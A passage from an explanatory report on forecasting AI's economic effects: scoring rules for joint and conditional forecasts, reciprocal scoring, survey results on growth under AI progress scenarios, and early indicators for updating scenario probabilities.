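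The shared-cause forecaster scores better if all three outcomes happen or none do, and worse in all six mixed cases. If she is right about the shared cause, she can expect to lead by about 0.12 per set of three outcomes.

If A, B and C all happen, adding up their separate logarithmic scores gives both forecasters 3.73, which is also the independent forecaster's joint score. Scoring outcomes separately therefore gives every forecaster the score they would get if they believed the outcomes were independent.

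The chain rule offers a way to calculate the joint score from conditional forecasts. The shared-cause forecaster gives A 40%, B 46.9% if A happens, and C 52% if both happen. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so her joint score is the sum of three scores:

0.92 + 0.76 + 0.65 = 2.33

Starting with C gives the same total. This is not true of the Brier score, where the squared penalties for the three steps add up to 0.87 in one order and 0.84 in the other.

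The separate steps also show where a forecaster went wrong. One forecaster revised her probabilities only half as far as she should have, giving B 38.4% and C 36%. Her joint score is 2.90, and nearly two thirds of the extra penalty comes from C.

### Several amounts at once

Many forecasts concern amounts, such as economic growth and electricity use. For one amount, forecasters often use the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the ranked score to every possible threshold. For several amounts together, the *energy score* generalises it:

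Energy = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of actual values, X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, E is an average over these draws, and the bars denote straight-line distance. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the truth. The second corrects for the forecast's spread, so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual uncertainty.

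The *variogram score* looks at differences between pairs of amounts:

Variogram = sum over pairs of (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The organisers choose the power p and can give some pairs more weight. An analyst can compute both scores from a list of simulated futures, without a formula for the joint distribution. The analyst should first put the amounts on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the scores.

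Suppose growth and electricity use are each equally likely to be low (−1) or high (1). One forecaster thinks they always move together, and another thinks they are independent. With p = 1, their scores are:

| Forecast | Energy: both high | Energy: one high, one low | Variogram: both high | Variogram: one high, one low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move together | 0.71 | 1.29 | 0 | 4 |
| Independent | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

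The variogram score separates the forecasters more clearly, but it doesn't detect errors that shift both amounts equally. A forecaster who correctly expected the amounts to move together, but forecast both 100 units too high, would also score 0 if both turned out high. The energy score would penalize this error.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) reviews the weaknesses of the energy score and the variogram score. The energy score is strictly proper, but it responds more to errors in the average than to errors in the dependence between amounts, and it discriminates between forecasts less well as the number of amounts grows. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander and Coulon, 2021) compared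 the scores in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates, and a variogram score with p = 0.5 performed best. Pic and colleagues repeat the advice to use several scores, which is sensible because economic data under AI may behave differently from the data in those simulations.

### When the truth is late or disputed

FRI's panelists will wait more than five years to learn how accurate their forecasts were. Reciprocal scoring gives them a result much sooner by scoring them against other forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two independent groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast.

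The method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. If everyone expects the other group to work hard to find the truth, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate. But if everyone expects a lazy answer, giving that answer also scores well. In the paper's example, three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all answer 0, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They would rule out the first two answers if everyone knew that at least one person always does the work, and expected careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

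The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the control group.

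Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy scoring on a second measure, which summed the squared distances between the result and five percentiles of each forecast. But that measure isn't proper, because a forecaster minimises it by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The accuracy group's median forecasts covered a narrower range on eight of the ten questions, which may explain some of that group's advantage.

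The larger limitation is that these were short-term questions with plenty of public data. Matching a good panel is easier when everyone can look up the current oil price than when they have to forecast what AI will be like in 2030.

In a second test, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' median estimate for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been almost 317,000 before October.

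Reciprocal scoring can also reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster has seen an unreleased AI system and gives rapid progress a 40% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 15%. To score well, she should report 15%, which leaves out what she learned from the system. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams can find an obscure article this way, but not a company's secret. In an anonymous survey after the second test, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

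Other peer-based methods are meant to let unpopular answers score well. Under *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority chose it. In *choice-matching*, a person's reward depends partly on how well others who chose the same answer predicted the group's responses. Both methods need assumptions about how people's opinions affect their expectations of others, and both reward honest answers, which may not be accurate.

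FRI's vote in December 2030 also scores forecasters against a panel, but the panelists will have seen five more years of evidence. A forecaster with an unusual view in 2025 can expect them to agree with her if events prove her right. A sensible compromise for AI scenarios would be to use reciprocal scores for early feedback and the later vote for the final result.

### When the condition fails

Karger and colleagues asked economists how fast the economy would grow under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Only one of these scenarios can happen. If progress is moderate, nobody will observe what growth would have been under slow or rapid progress, so the organisers have to void those forecasts.

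They might be tempted to score every forecast against actual growth instead. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress 14%, and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2.5% otherwise. If the organisers use squared error and score her "rapid" forecast whatever happens, her best answer is:

0.14 × 4% + 0.86 × 2.5% = 2.71%

This is her unconditional forecast, and it hides the effect the question was meant to measure. If the organisers void the forecast when the condition fails, her best answer is 4%, because she is scored only in rapid worlds and her answer doesn't change how likely those worlds are.

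Voiding questions about scenarios that don't occur keeps the incentive to forecast honestly, but gives forecasters less reason to work hard on scenarios they consider unlikely. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14% chance, a $100 prize for accuracy in that scenario is worth at most $14 to her. If she gives it 0%, she has no financial reason to think about it. The organisers should leave void questions out of her average, because 0 is a perfect score and counting them as 0 would improve her result.

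Reciprocal scoring doesn't void a conditional forecast when the condition fails to come true, because it compares the forecast with another group's forecast, which exists either way. The COVID-19 teams could therefore receive scores for policies that the government never adopted.

### One question, one result

A scenario question with three possible answers produces a single result, which says little about skill. Karger and colleagues also surveyed superforecasters, who on average gave 45.0% to slow progress and 12.6% to rapid, and the general public, who gave 40.8% and 18.1%. Their logarithmic scores would be:

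| Scenario that happens | Economists | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Rapid | 1.97 | 2.07 | 1.71 |

Each of these groups comes first under one of the three results. Second place can also depend on the score. If progress is moderate, superforecasters beat the public on the logarithmic score, but the public narrowly beats them on the Brier score (0.547 to 0.550, where lower is better) because it spread the rest of its probability more evenly across the other two results. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so organisers should choose the score before they know the result.

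If the economists' probabilities were exactly right, their expected lead on the logarithmic score over someone who gives each scenario a probability of one third would be 0.10 per question. The standard deviation of that lead would be about 0.40, so it would take around 60 independent questions of this kind for the expected average lead to be twice its standard error.

Asking the same question every year wouldn't provide 60 independent results, because slow progress by 2029 makes slow progress by 2030 more likely. Splitting the question into research, software, creative work, everyday assistance and robotics would give five results, but these wouldn't be fully independent either, because they share causes. Metaculus recommends judging forecasters on many questions about different topics over a long period. FRI could do this with LEAP's shorter-term questions and then give more weight to the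 scenario forecasts of panelists who did well, although panelists who are good at predicting next year's benchmarks may not be good at predicting the state of AI in 2030.

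## Forecasting other quantities within each scenario

A forecast of economic growth depends on both how fast AI will advance and how that will affect the economy. A conditional forecast separates these two questions. For example, the organisers tell every respondent to assume rapid progress, so any remaining disagreement should be about its consequences. They also ask how likely rapid progress is, which shows how much respondents disagree about the pace of AI progress.

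### The economists' study

Karger and colleagues asked both questions between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they were left with 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. For most results they combine the AI company and policy groups as "AI experts".

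Respondents gave a probability for each of FRI's three scenarios, then forecast the economy unconditionally and under each scenario. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the start of 2030 or 2050. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, excluding soldiers and people in institutions such as prisons. The table shows average scenario probabilities and median forecasts.

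| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | | | | |
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 38% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate or rapid progress | 61.4% | 62% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| **Annual growth** | | | | |
| 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
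| 2050, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| **Labour-force participation** | | | | |
| 2030, unconditional | 61.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 2030, if progress is rapid | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| 2050, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

Every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. Economists gave it 14.0% on average, and the median AI expert gave it 15%.

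The economists expected considerable progress in AI but almost no change in growth from its 2.4% average over the previous five years. In their written explanations, they noted that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

According to Karger and colleagues, if the US economy grew at the rate economists forecast for the rapid scenario, it would be 25% larger in 2050 than under the economists' unconditional forecast. But no group forecast anything close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

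The economists were also less certain about outcomes if progress is rapid. In that scenario, their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2050 were 1.0% and 7.0%, compared with 0.4% and 5.0% unconditionally. For participation in the same scenario, the percentiles were 45.5% and 61.0%.

Some of these figures depend heavily on how the researchers weighted the answers. Only 26% of the participating economists had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the group they were drawn from, and too many were European. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave some economists up to 13 times as much weight as others. Without the weights, the economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress rises from 55% to 58%. That shift is almost as large as the 3.3-point difference between their unconditional and rapid forecasts for that year, so the 55% figure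 warrants caution.

### Do the scenario forecasts add up?

The *law of total probability* connects conditional forecasts to unconditional ones. For two events A and B:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The same rule works for the expected value of an amount, such as growth. If exactly one of three scenarios must happen, then a forecaster's unconditional average is her average for each scenario, multiplied by that scenario's probability and added up. For the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, this gives:

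0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%

The economists' stated forecast was 2.5%, which is very close. The table repeats the calculation for other quantities.

| Economists' median | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted sum | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.47% | 2.5% |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.59% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
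| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% |

The largest relative gap is for AI-assisted work hours in 2030, where the weighted sum is a quarter higher than the stated forecast. Lowering the probability of rapid progress wouldn't close the gap. Even if that probability were 0% and the other two scenarios kept their relative probabilities, the weighted sum would be 10.7%.

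This doesn't prove that any economist was incoherent, because the law applies to averages and these forecasts are medians. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of exactly 7% if it happens and exactly 2% otherwise. Her average is 3%, but her median is 2%, because she gives 2% growth an 80% chance.

Taking the median of a group causes a second problem, since a different person may be in the middle for each question. Here are three invented forecasters of AI-assisted work hours, with only two scenarios to keep the example short:

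| | Probability of rapid | If not rapid | If rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Second | 10% | 8% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Third | 40% | 8% | 30% | 16.8% |
| Group | 20% (average) | 8% (median) | 30% (median) | 9.2% (median) |

Each forecaster's answers satisfy the law exactly, but the group's figures give 0.80 × 8% + 0.20 × 30% = 12.4%, well above its unconditional median of 9.2%. So a gap like the economists' can appear even when no member of the group has made a mistake, and a close match like the one for growth can hide mistakes that cancel out. The only reliable test is to check each person's answers separately.

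### Checking each person's answers

Karger and colleagues did this with seven checks on respondents' median forecasts. One compared the stated unconditional forecast with the weighted sum, but it flagged an answer only if the two differed by more than five times the stated forecast. Someone who stated growth of 2.5% would pass even if her scenarios implied 14%.

A stricter check required the unconditional forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. This is a logical requirement for medians as well as averages. A forecaster who thinks growth has at least an even chance of exceeding 2% in every scenario can't consistently give an unconditional median of 1.5%.

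The other checks flagged unusual answers that might be typing errors, such as growth above 30% or jobs and unemployment that added up to more than the whole labour force. They also flagged forecasts that didn't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress, effects of AI that changed direction between 2030 and 2050, and effects in the opposite direction to those forecast by more than 85% of respondents.

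The researchers invited the flagged experts and superforecasters to review their answers, but said they could leave them unchanged. Even so, asking people to look again because most others disagree may encourage some to conform. The researchers didn't contact the public. They then excluded forecasts that still failed the "between lowest and highest" check. For growth in 2030, this removed forecasts from 3 of 69 economists but 106 of 401 members of the public. The whole process changed the economists' medians very little, lowering their median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

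A further test used the full range of each forecast. Respondents had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality, but only for the unconditional and rapid cases. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of three percentiles, then calculated what each respondent's forecasts implied about the remaining futures, in which progress is slow or moderate.

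Sometimes no such belief is possible. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of about 5% if it happens, with higher and lower growth equally likely. Those forecasts imply at least a 15% chance of growth above 5% overall. But her unconditional forecast is a bell curve centred on 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which puts that chance at only 0.6%. Her unconditional forecast is so narrow that the researchers' calculation gives a negative variance for the slow and moderate futures, which is impossible.

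In their main text, Karger and colleagues report that 11–21% of economists' distributions were incoherent, depending on the question and the year. Their appendix gives lower figures, from 5.7% to 15.6%. For the public, the share ranges from 22% to 42%. Some of these failures may come from the fitted curves rather than the respondents' beliefs, since three percentiles don't determine the shape of a distribution.

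### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues next asked how much of the uncertainty about the economy comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. They measured uncertainty by *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, and used a rule called the *law of total variance*:

Total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Their own illustration has two invented forecasters of growth. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it 10%, and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise. The calculation then has five steps:

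1. **Average the probabilities.** Rapid progress gets 25%.
2. **Find average growth in each scenario.** A forecaster who thinks a scenario is likelier counts for more in it, so A has 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario. The averages are 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without.
3. **Calculate the variance between scenarios.** This is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39.
4. **Calculate the variance within scenarios.** The forecasters' own uncertainty contributes 0.47, and their disagreement about growth in a given scenario adds 0.19.
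5. **Split the variance between scenarios in the same way.** If A and B both used the averages from step 2, A would expect growth of 4.38% overall and B 2.78%, purely because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. This disagreement accounts for 0.65 of the 5.39. The rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

The total is 6.05, and 89% of it lies between the scenarios. Disagreement about AI progress makes up 11% of the total, and disagreement about its consequences makes up 3%.

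The economists' actual forecasts gave almost the reverse. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Only 5.1% of the variance lies between scenarios (the two rounded figures add up to slightly more). The other outcomes look similar. Among the economists, the share between scenarios was largest for wealth inequality in 2030, at 6.1%, and close to zero for household income. When Karger and colleagues included the AI experts, the share for wealth inequality in 2030 was 5.2%.

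The share is small mainly because the economists expected the scenarios to have similar effects on growth. Given a 14% probability of rapid progress, a share of 5.1% implies that their average growth forecast is only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. An economist who raises her probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20% would then raise her growth forecast by about 0.1 percentage points. If the gap were 5 points and everything else were the same, about 58% of the variance would lie between scenarios.

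### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in October 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, a sceptic and an enthusiast who agreed on what AI will be able to do would forecast similar growth.

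Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for the people they surveyed. In the table above, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario will happen.

A simpler comparison supports them. Sixteen economists forecast growth of at least 5% by 2030 if progress is rapid. Their median unconditional forecast for participation in 2050 was 53.3%, while the other economists' was 60.0%. The gap is smaller, and in an unexpected direction, when the economists are divided by how likely they thought rapid progress was. Those who gave it an above-median probability forecast 60.0%, and the rest 58.0%. An economist's view of what powerful AI would do to the economy is therefore a better guide to her forecast than how soon she expects it, though these groups are small.

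However, several features of the study make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is.

The first is that the analysis combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave a full range only for the rapid one. The economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress is. The middle half of their probabilities ran from 16.8% to 60.0%, compared with 6.7% to 20.0% for rapid progress. If economists forecast different growth because some expect slow progress and others moderate, the analysis counts that difference as disagreement about economics. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't overturn the result. Using the economists' medians, moving 43 percentage points of probability from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points, while the middle half of their unconditional growth forecasts covers a full point.

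Removing the incoherent distributions also favours the researchers' conclusion. Forecasters are most likely to fail the coherence test if they think rapid progress is fairly likely and would change the economy greatly, and these beliefs together create variance between scenarios. The effect should be small for economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, since only 7% of the distributions failed.

The dates may matter more, because FRI's scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts labelled "2030" cover the five years that end at the beginning of that year. Even if AI reaches the rapid level in December 2030, most of this growth will have happened with much weaker systems. The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite problem, because AI could progress slowly until 2030 and still be extremely capable by 2045. Economists evidently expected some catching up, as their forecast for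 AI-assisted work hours in the slow scenario rises from 8% in 2030 to 25% in 2050. A question about growth from 2031 to 2035 would better test how each scenario affects the economy.

Respondents may also have pictured different worlds from the same description. Under the "best match" rule, a rapid world could be one that only slightly exceeds the moderate scenario or one that goes far beyond the rapid one. Two economists who agree completely about economics would then give different growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was limited. Respondents whose explanations departed from the scenario text usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

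The word "economics" is also a problem because the 16.1% includes every reason economists disagree about growth in a given scenario, and many of these have nothing to do with AI. For example, an economist who expects a trade war will give a low forecast in all three scenarios. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where AI has less effect. Comparing how much each economist's forecast rises between the slow and rapid scenarios would remove these general differences, because a trade war that lowers both forecasts equally would cancel out.

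Cunningham was also writing about a wider debate. The people who predict the most extreme growth may expect AI far more capable than the rapid scenario describes, and Karger and colleagues say that their sample and scenarios may not capture such views. Cunningham could be right about the most extreme forecasters but wrong about academic economists. The study shows that telling economists to assume very capable AI is not enough to make them forecast explosive growth. It is less clear whether they fully imagined such AI, especially because the survey showed a graph of past growth next to the question, which may have anchored their answers.

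### A conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The difference between growth forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress isn't necessarily the effect of AI. A world with rapid progress probably also differs from one with slow progress in investment, regulation and the risk of war, and a careful forecaster will take these differences into account.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of an investment boom. Growth is 3% with a boom and 2% without one, and AI has no effect on it at all. Rapid progress has a 30% chance during a boom and a 5% chance otherwise, so its overall probability is:

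0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 5% = 15%

Of that 15%, 12 points come from futures with a boom. A boom therefore has an 80% probability if progress is rapid and about 33% if it isn't. The forecaster should expect growth of 2.8% with rapid progress and 2.33% without it. Interpreting this difference of almost half a point as the effect of AI would be completely wrong.

The same issue affects the study's estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Karger and colleagues started from a participation rate of 62%. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55.0% if progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. The researchers attributed the difference of 4.2 percentage points to AI, multiplied it by 270 million people to get about 11 million, and rounded down. They warn that comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The calculation also assumes that AI eliminates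 no jobs in the slow scenario.

An organiser who wants a causal estimate has to ask for one. In the same survey, respondents were told to estimate the effects of government policies, such as paying up to $25,000 a year to retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation. They were to consider each policy in isolation, ignoring the political and other conditions that might lead to its adoption. Without that instruction, retraining might have looked harmful, because a government is more likely to introduce it when many people are losing their jobs. In a rapid world, the economists expected retraining to raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point. An organiser could similarly ask how growth would change if a new algorithm made AI much more capable while investment and policy stayed the same.

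### Conditioning on a single test result

A condition can also be much narrower than a scenario. In 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot survey in which 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters considered what would follow from particular evaluation results. The main outcome they considered was a threefold acceleration in AI progress, driven by AI that automates AI research.

METR measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counts as three times faster if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

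The experts' median probability for this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so much of the difference between the groups seems to depend on whether AI will be able to do such projects.

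A second condition was a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Neither group thought this would tell them much, because many already expected it to happen by 2027. The law of total probability explains why an expected result can't raise a forecast very far. If E is the test result and A is the acceleration, then P(E) × P(A | E) can't be greater than P(A), so:

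P(A | E) ≤ P(A) / P(E)

Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the RE-Bench score an 80% chance can't put the acceleration above 10% after assuming that score. By the same rule, a forecaster who goes from 8% to 18% after assuming success on month-long projects can't have given that success more than a 44% chance. Organisers who want to learn what would change people's minds should therefore choose results that respondents consider possible but doubtful.

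A third condition was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under this condition, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The pilot also covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For all four, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart. If both had tripled their forecasts, for example, 0.4% would have become 1.2%, and 18% would have become 54%.

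As in the economists' study, people who assumed the same progress in AI still disagreed about its consequences. But the explanations they gave METR suggest that they weren't imagining the same AI. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also doubted that even artificial general intelligence would quickly change energy use, because of physical limits and human intervention.

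METR considers the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of a thousand or more. Still, the pilot shows that the main drawback of a narrow condition, such as a test score, is that respondents have to imagine the rest of the world themselves, even though the condition is easier to verify than a scenario several paragraphs long. Asking respondents how likely artificial general intelligence would be after a threefold acceleration would show how much of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about AI.

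## Updating scenario probabilities with early indicators

FRI's panelists won't learn which scenario happened until December 2030, which is too late to prepare for it. An *indicator* is an early, checkable event that is more likely in some scenarios than in others. A forecaster can choose indicators for 2027 or 2028, decide beforehand what each would mean, and then revise her probabilities while they are still useful. METR and FRI did something similar in their pilot by asking how particular test results would change people's forecasts.

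### From a scenario to questions that resolve sooner

Researchers at RAND and Metaculus have published a procedure called *integrated strategic forecasting*, which combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. It has five steps:

1. The team agrees on the topic, the period and who will use the results.
2. It writes scenarios, breaks each one down into drivers and signals, and turns the signals into questions that will resolve clearly.
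3. It draws a map that connects every question to its signal and driver, and ranks the questions.
4. As forecasts come in, it feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, the team checks whether its breakdown was wrong.
5. It briefs policymakers at a time that suits their planning, then repeats the process.

RAND's *Issue Decomposition* defines a driver as something that directly influences the larger question, and a signal as a metric or event that shows how a driver is changing. In FRI's rapid scenario, one driver might be AI's ability to do experimental science, and a signal might be how long AI can direct a laboratory without help. A forecasting question based on this signal could be: "By the end of 2027, will an AI system plan and direct a month of experiments in a working laboratory, with people only carrying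 out its instructions?"

In an example from RAND, planners deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland want to know whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. Forecasters can begin by estimating how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after fighting in Ukraine ends.

For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology imagined worst-case scenarios, worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them, and then wrote forecasting questions with Metaculus. Starting from worst cases is a good way to find warning signs, but those signs may not help distinguish milder futures from one another. Some scenarios already include indicators, such as the dated predictions in *AI 2027*, a narrative about the development of superhuman AI.

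A breakdown can easily produce more questions than forecasters have time to answer, so the RAND and Metaculus procedure selects questions by *value of information*, meaning how much the answer is likely to improve a decision. As a rough guide, the most useful questions are about drivers that are both uncertain and important to the policy.

The researchers call their approach exploratory, and examples of its use are easier to find than evidence that it improves decisions. RAND also has an AI forecasting system of the same name. Mint's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that The Economist asked RAND to use the system to estimate how likely Iran's regime was to collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The system's estimate was 20%, made without classified intelligence or any human check of its inputs and outputs. One forecast can't show whether the system is accurate,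 since either result is compatible with a 20% chance. To test the wider procedure properly, researchers could give two groups of planners the same scenarios, give only one group the forecasts, and compare their decisions.

### Question clusters and Foretell

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded the team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament, had proposed a similar approach years earlier. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) presented forecasting tournaments as a way to open closed minds in needlessly polarised debates. But a question precise enough to resolve clearly is usually too narrow to settle such a debate. His solution was the *question cluster*, a set of short-term questions that each resolve clearly and whose answers together make one side's view of the future more or less plausible.

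Treasurers Roundtable's *TR 2021 Strategic Foresight* (2021) compares these questions to signposts and recommends choosing them for their diagnostic value, so that people don't just look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Each question must also pass the *clairvoyance test*, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means.

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried a simplified version of Tetlock's proposal on a platform called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, began with a grid of two factors for 2025, US–China tensions and the fortunes of the US AI industry. They kept three of its four cells:

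- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise and the AI industry booms.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall and the AI industry booms.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the AI industry declines.

They then broke the scenarios down into "predictors", such as rising tensions, and found metrics for each, such as trade volume. According to CSET's *Introducing Foretell*, the metrics covered the next three to 18 months. About 1,000 people had registered to forecast them, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

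To find surprises, Page and colleagues compared the crowd's forecast of each metric with a projection from past data. They divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval and called the result the *trend departure*. For 2021, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 142/156, or 0.9. Trade in 2019 had been only $109 billion below its projection, but the departure was larger, at 1.5, because earlier trade had been steadier and the interval was only $71 billion wide.

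The table shows the average departure for each predictor, and whether it counted for or against each scenario.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Tense Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Defense Department spending on AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial spending on AI research | 0.2 | For | For | Against |
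| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Not used | Against | For |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | Not used | For | Against |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and that commercial spending slightly favoured Tense Balance. They didn't combine the predictors into one number for each scenario because they thought this would magnify errors without adding insight. If you average the departures in the table, counting those against a scenario as negative, Virtually Integrated gets 0.9, Tense Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. The scenario that Page and colleagues considered least likely comes first, entirely because of one metric, the number of remote jobs for software engineers. AI did boom by 2025, but tensions with China hardly eased, so that average would have been misleading.

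In March 2021, CSET announced that the crowd had outperformed projections from historical data on the 16 questions resolved so far. CSET said only that crowd forecasting "might be an effective tool" for spotting departures from a trend. The result is evidence that the crowd could forecast the metrics, but it doesn't show that those metrics could identify the right scenario. CSET also tried the method on the future of the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley, using the crowd's forecasts to help settle disagreements among experts.

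According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger US government forecasting programme, in January 2022. RAND later took over INFER, and the platform has since closed. RAND's archive of it lists 409 published questions, of which 298 were scored. RAND still helps clients break down strategic questions, and now gets crowd forecasts from commercial platforms.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

A trend departure measures how surprising a change would be. To revise the probability of a scenario, a forecaster needs to know how likely the change is in each scenario. *Bayes' rule* then gives the new probability:

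P(scenario | indicator) = P(scenario) × P(indicator | scenario) / P(indicator)

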